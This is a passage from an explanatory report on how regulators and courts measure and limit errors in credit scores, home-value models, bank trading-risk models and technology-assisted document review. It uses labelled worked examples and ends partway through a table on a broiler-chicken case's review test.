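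The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, reported in 2015 that 25.9 million US adults had no credit file in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) lowered that figure to 13.5 million because the original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts.

| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
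|---|---|---|---|
| Have a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Have a file but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Have no file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The correction hardly changed the total share of adults without a score, but it moved millions of them from "no file" to "file but no score", the group that could get scores under a looser rule. In 2020, about 25 million adults had a file but no score, and 7 million had no file. The 25 million figure depends on the scoring model, and the CFPB used one with a relatively narrow definition of a scorable file.

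The companies' own counts are higher. In 2022, FICO put the number of people with too little data at 28 million and those with no file at 25 million, citing the CFPB's old figure to support the second number. VantageScore says its current model, VantageScore 4.0, can score about 33 million more adults than FICO's models can. That is more than the CFPB's 25 million, perhaps partly because the CFPB removed suspected fragments of other people's files. Neither company can score someone who has no file.

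### Can a thin file support a useful score?

VantageScore argues that scoring more people lets lenders find good borrowers they would otherwise overlook. In its 2026 study, nearly 5 million of the 33 million scored at least 620, a common minimum for mortgages. An earlier breakdown on the company's website put the number at or above 620 at 13.03 million, so the estimate has fallen by more than half.

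FICO replies that most of these people are not about to take out a mortgage. Its paper *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal* divides the 33 million into 24 million with dormant files, 7 million with only negative information and 2 million who are new to credit. Fewer than 4% of the dormant group apply for any kind of credit, and nobody in the negative-information group scores above 570 on any model. FICO also points out that only 1,388 of nearly two million recent mortgages, or 0.07%, went to borrowers without a score on Classic FICO, its older model. This last figure is weak evidence because the mortgages come from a system built around Classic FICO, so people without a score were less likely to appear in the data.

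The two companies also disagree about accuracy. FICO's *Why Bureau Data Alone Can’t Score More Consumers* reports that models built only on the sparse or old files of 28 million people predicted poorly. VantageScore's *How Using Modern Credit Score Model Development Methodology and Data* reports that newly scored people default about as quickly as conventionally scored people with similar scores, and that accuracy over 24 months is similar.

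VantageScore's finding about default behaviour and FICO's finding of weak prediction could both be right, because calibrated scores can still rank borrowers badly. If 10% of thin-file borrowers default and a model gives all of them a score that implies a 10% risk, they will default as often as others with that score, but a lender can't use the score to choose which of them to approve. VantageScore's claim of similar predictive accuracy, however, conflicts with FICO's result, and settling the disagreement would require an outside test on thin files.

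A low score can also be worse for an applicant than none. FICO quotes consumer advocates who worried that looser scoring rules would mainly add people with poor scores, who would be refused or pushed into expensive loans. A lender might examine the rent payments and bank statements of someone without a score, but automatically refuse someone with a score of 560. But if the lender refuses everyone without a score, even a rough score can only help the applicant.

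### The errors a lender never sees

A lender learns whether the applicants it approves repay their loans, but it usually can't learn whether those it refused would have repaid. The invented example below shows what the lender would see if it knew whether each of 1,000 applicants would repay.

| Score | Applicants | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 580 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 580–619 | 150 | 24 | 126 |
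| 620–659 | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| 660–719 | 250 | 10 | 240 |
| 720 and above | 300 | 3 | 297 |

The lender approves everyone at or above its cut-off:

| Cut-off | Approved | Defaults among approved | Refused who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 900 | 53 (5.9%) | 70 |
| 620 | 750 | 29 (3.9%) | 196 |
| 660 | 550 | 13 (2.4%) | 380 |

Raising the cut-off from 580 to 620 avoids 24 defaults and turns away 126 more people who would have repaid, about five for each default avoided. Raising it again to 660 turns away 11 or 12 such people for each default avoided. If a default costs the lender ten times what it earns on a good loan, only the first change is profitable. This is Chow's reasoning applied to refusals instead of abstentions. The lender's calculation omits the harm to the refused applicant, who may lose a house.

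With a cut-off score of 620, the lender sees 29 wrong decisions among 750 loans, an error rate of 3.9%. It also refused 196 good borrowers, so it made 225 wrong decisions on 1,000 applications, or 22.5%. A regulator that capped the error rate on approved loans would push lenders to refuse more people.

The lender can recover some of the missing outcomes by checking how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though this leaves out anyone who got no loan. It can also extrapolate from approved borrowers with similar files, which assumes that the two groups behave alike. The most reliable method is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off. Approving 25 of the 250 refused applicants in the example would show that about 20 repay, but about five would default, and few lenders would accept that without a reason.

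Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between scores. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or K-S, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the shares of defaulters and good borrowers who score below it. When the score is used to flag defaulters, K-S equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one at the best cut-off. In the example, 54 of 83 defaulters (65%) and 196 of 917 good borrowers (21%) score below a cut-off of 620, for a K-S of 0.44. On the 750 approved loans alone, the same score has a K-S of only 0.31, because the approval rule has already removed the applicants who were easiest to identify as risky.

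The same thing happens in the loan data of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy most conventional US mortgages. They historically required a Classic FICO score of at least 620, so their data include almost no applicants below that. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* estimates that this gap can reduce the measured performance of the score used for selection by as much as 15%. FICO benefits from this argument, but the arithmetic supports the direction of the effect.

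### A minimum of 0.35

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may require a credit score only if it has passed a formal test. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, made this a rule in 2019. According to eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), a score in the first round of applications had to meet a benchmark that the two companies chose. In any later round, a new score must be more accurate than every score they already require. It must also stay accurate at two or more points in the economic cycle.

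For the first round, Fannie Mae's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score*, the 2020 invitation to applicants, set a minimum K-S of 0.35. The companies based this minimum on how well Classic FICO had predicted defaults on loans they bought between July 2016 and June 2017. A default meant a payment at least 90 days late within two years of the purchase. The minimum applied only to that round, and a score that met it could still be turned down.

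By the same measure, IDx-DR's trial result would be 0.77. The comparison is unfair because IDx-DR detects existing disease, while a credit score has to predict the effects of future job losses and divorces, but it shows how much error is tolerated in lending. At a K-S of 0.35, the best cut-off might catch 60% of future defaulters and refuse 25% of the people who would repay.

In later rounds, the rule requires every new score to beat the old one, which avoids the slow decline that can arise when each medical device has only to match its predecessor. The rule doesn't state how much better the new score must be, or whether the difference must be larger than chance could explain. The test also uses only loans that the companies bought. They planned to examine applications that didn't lead to a purchase too, but only for the fair-lending assessment of how a score treats different groups. Coverage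 is one of many factors in a second, broader business assessment, which sets no minimum for it.

### Two scores, one price list

Five models entered the first round, and FHFA approved two of them in October 2022: VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, a newer FICO model that tracks how balances change over time. In *FHFA’s Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024), the agency's Office of Inspector General took no position on the choice, but found that FHFA had never written down an explicit conclusion that the approved models were safe for the two companies, as the law requires them to be.

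Documents released in 2026 showed that the companies had wanted only FICO 10T and that FHFA had overruled them, according to National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. FICO called this proof that its model had won, but acknowledged that nearly all of the analysis was redacted. The companies had completed the business assessment for all five models, which the rule allows only for models that pass the accuracy test. They therefore probably did not object to VantageScore 4.0 for falling below the test's minimum of 0.35.

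FHFA announced in July 2025 that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 (American Banker, *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge*). The first approved lenders could not deliver loans using the score until April 2026, according to FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). A pilot with 50 lenders followed, and in September the agency opened the score to all lenders. FICO 10T is further behind, with its first pilot loans targeted for December 2027 (Once, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, 2026). The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both scores from January 2027.

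Since October 1, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have used one table of risk-based fees for Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. Lenders previously had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). FICO says the deduction reflected different default risks at the same score. If so, a single table undercharges for VantageScore loans. Bill Pulte, FHFA's director, said that two tables made "zero sense" and that lenders and consumers had asked for the change.

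Letting lenders choose the score for each loan can also inflate borrowers' scores, even if both scores are equally good. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, always using the higher one overstates borrowers' scores by about 11 points on average. FICO warns of this problem, and the released documents suggest that FHFA staff worried about it too. A study announced in Business Wire's *First of Its Kind Independent Study* disputes it, reporting that loans were much riskier when FICO was the higher score but not when VantageScore was.

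Studies comparing the scores' accuracy tend to favour whoever paid for them. VantageScore (2025) analysed ten years of mortgage data and reported that VantageScore 4.0 predicted 11.2% more defaults than Classic FICO. Critics writing in National Mortgage News objected that the most striking results came from loans with FICO scores of 720 or less, which puts FICO at a disadvantage for the reason described above. On the full sample, the critics found that Classic FICO did slightly better on two of three measures. A reply in National Mortgage News cited studies by JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and others that favoured VantageScore.

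Glowacki and Huff (2026), in *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, compared six snapshots of bureau data and found that FICO's newer model, FICO 10T, outperformed VantageScore 4.0 on all three measures tested. FICO commissioned that study and a second one, on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, from the actuarial firm Milliman. According to FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public*, the second study found that FICO 10T's K-S was about 5% higher than VantageScore's outside the pandemic years. If VantageScore's K-S were 0.40, FICO 10T's would be 0.42. Anyone can download the loan data and check the result, which makes it more credible than its funding would suggest. But the study covers only borrowers whom both models can score, so it provides almost no evidence about the 33 million people at the centre of the argument over access.

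### What the law limits instead

No US law caps how often a credit score may be wrong, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the data used to calculate scores. Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", and when someone disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. These rules protect a person whose file lists a stranger's debt, but not someone with an accurate file whom the model wrongly predicts will default.

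Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, comes closer to a performance standard. A lender may use an applicant's age in a scoring system only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender or its supplier must validate the system using accepted statistical principles and revalidate it periodically, but the regulation sets no minimum result.

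Regulation B also requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons, or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. "Your score was too low" is not enough. The regulation's sample notice includes "no credit file" and "limited credit experience", so applicants can find out that the system had too little information about them. The reasons explain the decision but don't show whether it was right. They are most useful to people who can correct a mistake or build a longer credit history before applying again.

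Fair-lending law can restrict where a lender sets its credit-score cut-off. Under a disparate-impact test, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group may be unlawful unless it serves a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory rule couldn't meet. Analysts often start with the four-fifths ratio, which federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978 but which has never been a binding limit for credit. The ratio is the approval rate of the group approved less often, divided by that of the group approved more often, and analysts look more closely when it is below 80%.

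Suppose the 1,000 applicants above come from two groups of 500:

| Cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 470 (94%) | 430 (86%) | 91% |
| 620 | 420 (84%) | 330 (66%) | 79% |
| 660 | 325 (65%) | 225 (45%) | 69% |

The ratio discourages lenders from setting high cut-offs, although low cut-offs lead to more defaults. It doesn't measure errors, so a lender that approved people by lottery would score close to 100%. Scoring more people doesn't necessarily improve the ratio either. In figures from VantageScore (2022), 24% of newly scorable African Americans reached a score of 620, compared with 38% of newly scorable white people.

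Federal support for disparate-impact tests has weakened. Regulation B long recognized an "effects test", but an executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed amending the regulation to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The proposal would not by itself rule out such claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. As of July 2026, FHFA's rule still required a fair-lending assessment of new credit scores but set no numerical pass mark.

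### A right to a human reviewer in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to make significant decisions about people by purely automated means only in limited circumstances, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, a refused applicant can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, rights that US law generally does not provide.

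SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that the EU's limits on automated decisions did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. In February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

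The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". A bank that follows the score 99% of the time is probably covered, but it is less clear whether one that follows it 80% of the time is. The right to human review also differs from the abstentions in medicine, because applicants have to ask for it after they are refused, and those who assume the computer was right may never ask. No rule requires lenders to record how often reviewers reverse a refusal. Those records would be valuable, because loans made after a reversal show whether people the score rejected go on to repay.

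## Bank models for home values and trading losses

A mortgage lender has to estimate what a home is worth as well as how likely the borrower is to repay, because it recovers its money by selling the home if the borrower defaults. Lenders increasingly use software to estimate the home's value, and US rules require them to ensure "a high level of confidence" in the estimate but don't specify how accurate it must be. Banks also use models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading in a day. An international rule raises a bank's capital requirement starting with the fifth time in a year that its losses exceed the estimate.

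### How a home-value model abstains

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's market price from recent nearby sales, property records and similar data. Freddie Mac's *Home Value Explorer* (2022) describes one that returns a value for 85% of the properties submitted to it, on average. The industry calls this share the hit rate, a form of coverage. According to Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods*, a hit depends on whether the model can find the address and how confident it is in its estimate. A supplier can adjust a model to favour either hit rate or accuracy.

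In Freddie Mac's sample report, a house in Durham, North Carolina, has an estimated value of $389,041, a range of $339,232 to $446,143, a confidence score of "M" and a forecast standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation is the expected spread of the errors, about 14% of the home's value. The range extends one standard deviation either side of the estimate, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about one in three such homes would sell outside their range.

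Another common measure is P10, the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price. For homes with a forecast standard deviation of 0.14, P10 would be only about 53% on the same assumption.

Confidence scores used to be hard to compare because one supplier might report "92", another "B" and a third "High" (Chrisman Commentary, *Turning Confidence into Clarity….Why the AVM Common Confidence Score Matters*, 2026). The Common Confidence Score replaces these with the probability that an estimate is within 10% of the true market value. MISMO (2026), the standards organization for US real estate finance, announced in April that six suppliers had adopted it.

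The same cut-off can mean different things on different confidence scales. HouseCanary, which sells AVMs, proposed using one only if the forecast standard deviation is below 0.15 or the confidence score is above 85%. These conditions would be equivalent if confidence were one minus the standard deviation. On the common scale, a standard deviation of 0.15 would score about 50%, and a score of 85% would require a standard deviation of about 0.07. A lender that switched to the common scale but kept its 85% cut-off would send far more homes to appraisers.

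When the first model returns no value or a low score, the lender can try a second one. The industry calls this a cascade. ICE Mortgage Technology's *ValuEdge Cascade* combines several models, including one designed to minimize large errors and another with a very high hit rate. An invented example shows the effect on 1,000 homes:

| Step | Homes received | Homes valued | Values within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
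| Model A | 1,000 | 700 | 595 (85%) |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Human appraiser | 100 | 100 | Not measured |

The two models together value 900 homes, and 735 of those values (82%) are within 10%. Adding Model B raises coverage from 70% to 90% and the selective error rate from 15% to 18%. The 200 homes that Model B values are twice as likely to get a bad estimate as the 700 that Model A values. AVMs tend to have low confidence on rural or unusual properties, according to the Appraisal Institute's *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026), so these 200 homes are more likely to be rural or unusual. The institute, which represents appraisers, adds that a standard confidence score doesn't make any model more accurate.

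Since 2010, US federal bank regulators have asked lenders to set their own minimum confidence scores for automated valuation models (AVMs). Their guidelines, published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, also ask lenders to have a procedure for getting an appraisal or using another method when an AVM's value is unreliable. Lenders should identify when not to use an AVM at all, such as after a natural disaster or for a home on an unusual plot.

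The guidelines warn against "value shopping", or trying several models and keeping the most convenient answer. As with credit scores, always taking the higher of two values inflates the result. For a $400,000 home, it adds roughly $23,000 on average if the models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%. A lender can avoid this by fixing the order of the cascade in advance.

### A "high level of confidence"

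The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required quality standards for automated valuation models (AVMs). Six federal agencies issued them in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), and the rule took effect on October 1, 2025. The rule applies to mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages into securities when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home for a lending or securitization decision. That includes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when they waive an appraisal. The rule does not cover AVMs that lenders use to monitor existing loans or review completed appraisals, or AVMs that licensed appraisers use in their own work.

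Companies must have policies and controls to ensure that the AVMs they use meet standards designed to:

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- guard against manipulated data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- require tests and reviews of random samples
- comply with nondiscrimination laws.

The first four come from the Act, and the agencies added the fifth. None of them includes a number. The rule does not define "a high level of confidence," set a minimum hit rate or P10, or specify how many homes a random sample should contain.

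The agencies argued that lenders differ too much in size, business and risk for one set of requirements, and that a more prescriptive rule would become "unmanageable over time" as the technology changed. They also wanted to limit compliance costs. They noted that the Act did not require prescriptive standards and that existing guidance already covered much of the detail.

Most of the roughly 50 comments supported this approach, but some asked for firmer requirements. One commenter argued that community banks may prefer clear instructions. Another wrote that consumers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large, and asked the agencies to make the 2010 guidelines a binding rule. The agencies replied that a rule would be harder to update and that uniformity could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs. They were open to industry standards and independent testing bodies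 but did not require either.

Small lenders said they could not inspect a supplier's model and made too few loans to test it for discrimination. The agencies refused to exempt them, but said a lender need not run its own tests if it has an adequate way to judge the supplier's tests.

AVMetrics' *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2023), a comment from a company that tests AVMs, proposed something close to a numerical limit. It recommended P10 as a universal confidence score and suggested that an independent body could certify an AVM for one use if it scored above 80, and for a lower-risk use if it scored above 70. AVMetrics also predicted that many lenders would do "the absolute minimum" on fair lending until a regulator declared some method inadequate. It estimated that rigorous testing for discrimination would take 100 to 400 hours a year, while the agencies' figures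 came to 13 to 18 hours for the whole rule. AVMetrics would gain business from a testing requirement, but its prediction is plausible because a lender can't easily tell how much testing is enough.

The industry has since supplied the measure that the agencies left out. MISMO's *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance* (2025), which is partly intended to help lenders comply with the rule, standardizes the score, but each lender still chooses its own cut-off. Veros, one of the six suppliers, warns users to verify that a supplier's scores match the standard's definition before relying on them. A lender can do this by checking whether about 85% of the homes that scored about 85% sold for within 10% of the estimate.

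Federal agencies and state attorneys general enforce the rule, each for the companies under its authority. No particular error rate triggers a penalty.

### The guidance behind the rule

Much of the existing guidance the agencies cited came from SR 11-7, a 2011 document on "model risk" from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered almost any quantitative model a bank might use but set no minimum accuracy. It asked banks to have each model validated by people with no stake in it, to compare its forecasts with what happened, and to review it at least once a year.

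On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their earlier model risk guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick's list of withdrawn documents does not include the 2010 appraisal guidelines.

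The new guidance keeps the main methods. Independent experts should be able to challenge a model and get it changed. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank that urgently needs a model before then should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The bank should compare the model's output with real outcomes and consider adjusting or rebuilding it if errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds. The timing of reviews now depends on the model.

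The bigger change is that the new guidance has less force. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But the agencies had justified a short AVM rule partly by pointing to the detailed guidance behind it, and 20 months later three of them replaced much of that guidance with something weaker. The AVM rule still binds lenders of every size.

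The new guidance covers machine-learning models, including many AVMs and credit scores, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves what controls the excluded systems need. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

### Counting bad trading days

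The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes capital standards that its members put into national law. In 1996 it let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses, and added a test to discourage them from underestimating the risk.

Each day, the bank estimates a loss so large that it should lose more on only one day in 100. This estimate is its 99% value at risk, or VaR. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a sound model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly $k$ exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

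$$P(k)=\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{250-k}$$

The chance of no exceptions, for example, is 0.99 to the 250th power, or 8.1%. The Committee started the yellow zone at the first count where the chance of that many exceptions or fewer reaches 95%, and the red zone where it reaches 99.99%.

| Exceptions | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
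| 0 | 8.1% | 8.1% | Green | 3.00 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 28.6% | Green | 3.00 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 54.3% | Green | 3.00 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 75.8% | Green | 3.00 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 89.2% | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 95.9% | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 98.6% | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 99.6% | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | 0.3% | 99.9% | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.08% | 99.98% | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 99.995% | Red (10 or more) | 4.00 |

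A sound model has a 10.8% chance of landing in yellow, about one year in nine, and only about one chance in 4,000 of landing in red. The test is less good at catching poor models:

| True chance of an exception each day | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of a green result. Starting the yellow zone at four exceptions would cut that to 26% but also flag 24% of sound models. With only 250 days of data, no cut-off avoids both problems, so the Committee gave supervisors discretion in the yellow zone, where a bank can argue that its exceptions came from bad luck instead of a faulty model. In the red zone, supervisors presume the model is at fault, investigate it and can withdraw permission to use it.

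### What an exception costs

Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement for trading was normally its average VaR over the past 60 days, scaled to a ten-day holding period, times the multiplier in the table. A bank whose scaled average was $100 million needed $300 million in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million after ten.

These increases have a statistical basis. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the bank's estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%. On a bell curve, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is 2.33 standard deviations from the average, compared with 2.05 for the loss exceeded on 2% of days. The estimate would therefore need to be about 1.13 times as large, which raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.4. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives a multiplier of almost 4.

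The extra charge is thus closer to a correction than a fine, and it doesn't fully remove the incentive to underestimate risk. A bank whose exceptions occur on 2% of days often stays in the green zone and faces no extra charge. Under the same bell-curve assumption, its capital would be about 4% lower on average than with a sound model, before any action by its supervisor.

A bank can count exceptions because it gets a new trading result every working day and an exception has one definition, a loss larger than the estimate. The counting period is also fixed, so the bank can't choose a favourable one. By contrast, the retinal scanner's developers had to enrol 900 people to measure its errors once.

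The weakest assumption is that the days are independent. Exceptions tend to cluster in crises, when several large losses can occur within weeks, so a reasonable model can reach the yellow zone more often than the table implies. In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets, the European Union let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a bank's model. This avoided raising capital requirements during the crisis, but it also let supervisors relax the limit when the models were performing worst.

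### How later Basel rules changed the count

Counting exceptions ignores their size, so a loss slightly above the estimate counts the same as one ten times as large. VaR also doesn't measure how bad the worst days could be. After the 2008 crisis, the Committee required banks to add a second VaR calculated from a period of severe market stress. Its 2019 rules then based capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days.

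An average of rare losses is harder to check than a yes-or-no count, so the Committee kept the 99% VaR for testing, along with the 250-day window and the zones. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red, which is still an increase of a third. Banks must count exceptions against both their actual results and the results they would have had with the previous day's positions unchanged, and the higher count applies.

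Under the 2019 rules, a day also generally counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the VaR estimate or the day's result. The strict count in the medical studies treats abstentions the same way. This prevents a bank from improving its record by having its model produce no estimate on difficult days.

Individual trading desks now have their own limits. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must use a standard formula instead of its model. These limits catch only very poor models. A desk with exceptions on 5% of days, five times the intended rate, would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time.

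### Could regulators count valuation errors this way?

An AVM's errors are easier to count than the AVM rule might suggest, because the industry has agreed that a good estimate is one within 10% of market value, and a sale provides a price to compare it with. AVMetrics already sends suppliers between 750,000 and 1.2 million test records a quarter, and they return their estimates within 48 hours. AVMetrics withholds the sale prices, which is essential because a model given the price could simply repeat it.

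If a regulator took 250 recently sold homes, each with a Common Confidence Score of 80%, it should expect about 50 of the estimates to be off by more than 10%. Using the Basel Committee's probability levels, the yellow zone would start at about 60 such errors and the red zone at about 75.

Counting errors against sale prices would still have two problems. If prices in a region suddenly fall, many estimates will be too high at once, so the errors, like trading losses in a crisis, would not be independent. Refinanced homes may also not sell for years, so the lender would have no sale price to check the estimate against, just as it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The count would therefore work best for loans to buy homes.

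A small lender might need years to collect 250 sales, while a supplier whose AVM serves many lenders could collect them in days. Some commenters therefore wanted the rule to apply to suppliers, but the Act places the duty on the lenders and securitizers that use the models.

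## Document review in litigation: how much may be missed

In a US lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other, which must search its files for them. A large company may have millions of emails, too many for its lawyers to read. Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software to decide which documents nobody needs to read. The unread documents pose the same problem as the chest X-rays that ChestLink signs off, but in a lawsuit the opponent has a strong interest in finding the mistakes.

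In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers start by labelling a sample of documents as relevant or not relevant to the requests. The software learns from these labels and ranks the rest. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, federal magistrate judge Peck (2012) gave TAR what appears to be its first approval from a US court. The software in that case scored each email from zero to 100, and the plan called for lawyers to correct its choices over seven rounds of at least 500 documents. In a newer version, continuous active learning, the software updates its ranking as lawyers read down the list, so they don't need a separate training stage. The lawyers eventually stop, and nobody reads the documents ranked below that point.

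### A million documents at 80% recall

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, the same quantity as sensitivity in medicine. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Prevalence, which lawyers also call richness, is the share of the collection that is relevant. The elusion rate is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant, and lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of them.

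Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 (2%) are relevant. Its lawyers read the 60,000 that the software ranks highest, find 16,000 relevant ones and stop. Recall is 80%. The other 4,000 relevant documents are among the 940,000 that nobody read, so the elusion rate is 0.43%.

That rate makes the review sound excellent, even though it missed a fifth of the relevant documents. The table shows what would happen if the lawyers read the same number of documents but the software ranked them less well.

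| Relevant documents found | Recall | Missed | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 16,000 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 20,000 | 2.1% |

When relevant documents are rare, almost any set of discarded documents is mostly irrelevant. If 2% of the documents are relevant, even a review that chose documents at random would have an elusion rate of only about 2%. A limit on elusion therefore means little unless the parties also know the prevalence of relevant documents.

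Recall is more informative but expensive to measure. To estimate a recall of 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the sample must contain about 246 relevant documents:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

At 2% prevalence, someone would have to read about 12,300 randomly chosen documents to find that many. If the lawyers already know how many relevant documents they found, they could sample only the discarded pile and read about 9,200.

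Actual samples are often much smaller. In Da Silva Moore, the parties used 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in a collection to within two percentage points. A sample that estimates elusion this closely can still leave a much wider margin on recall. In the example, 2,399 documents from the unread pile would include about ten relevant ones, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 89%.

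Recall figures also usually cover only the documents that reached the software. In litigation over its hip implants, Biomet first used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, according to The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023). The court allowed this, though other courts have disagreed about the practice. If keywords keep 80% of the relevant documents and the software then finds 80% of those, overall recall is 64%, but a test of the second step alone would show 80%.

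### Why the courts rarely choose a number

Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that it follows a reasonable inquiry. The plaintiffs in Da Silva Moore, a sex discrimination case, argued that the defense lawyers had to certify that their production was complete. Peck replied that the duty to certify completeness applied only to a party's initial disclosures, and that no lawyer searching three million emails could honestly do so. Courts must also weigh the cost of a search against its likely value to the case, a separate principle called proportionality.

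The defendant, a public relations company called MSL, wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at $5 each, or $200,000 in total. Peck refused to approve a cut-off before seeing how many relevant documents it would leave behind. The plaintiffs wanted a limit on how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample of discards before the method counted as a failure. They complained that leaving this open was "kicking the can down the road." Peck left it open because one "smoking gun" among the discards might justify retraining the software, while several documents that added nothing to the case might not matter. K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that a district judge upheld the orders in April 2012.

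In a medical trial, by contrast, researchers fix the goal before they see any results. Peck's reason is good, since recall counts a decisive email and a lunch invitation equally if both are technically relevant. But without a goal fixed in advance, each side can wait for the results and then argue for whatever standard suits it.

Peck's two later decisions on TAR also set no minimum recall for other cases to follow. In Rio Tinto v. Vale (2015), he called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use TAR if it wanted to, and wrote that the standard was neither perfection nor best practices. In Hyles v. New York City (2016), he left the choice of method to the party producing the documents.

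The best-known figures come from an antitrust case about broiler chickens. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, required each side to test its review on 3,000 documents. If a side used technology-assisted review (TAR), its sample contained 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant, 500 that a person had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. A lawyer who knew the case then judged the relevance of all 3,000 without seeing the earlier decisions. A party that relied entirely on human reviewers had to pass a similar test.

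The invented figures below apply this method to the million documents, assuming that reviewers marked 18,000 of the 60,000 they read as relevant.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 18,000 | 440 of 500 | 15,840 |
| Read and rejected | 42,000 | 10 of 500 | 840 |
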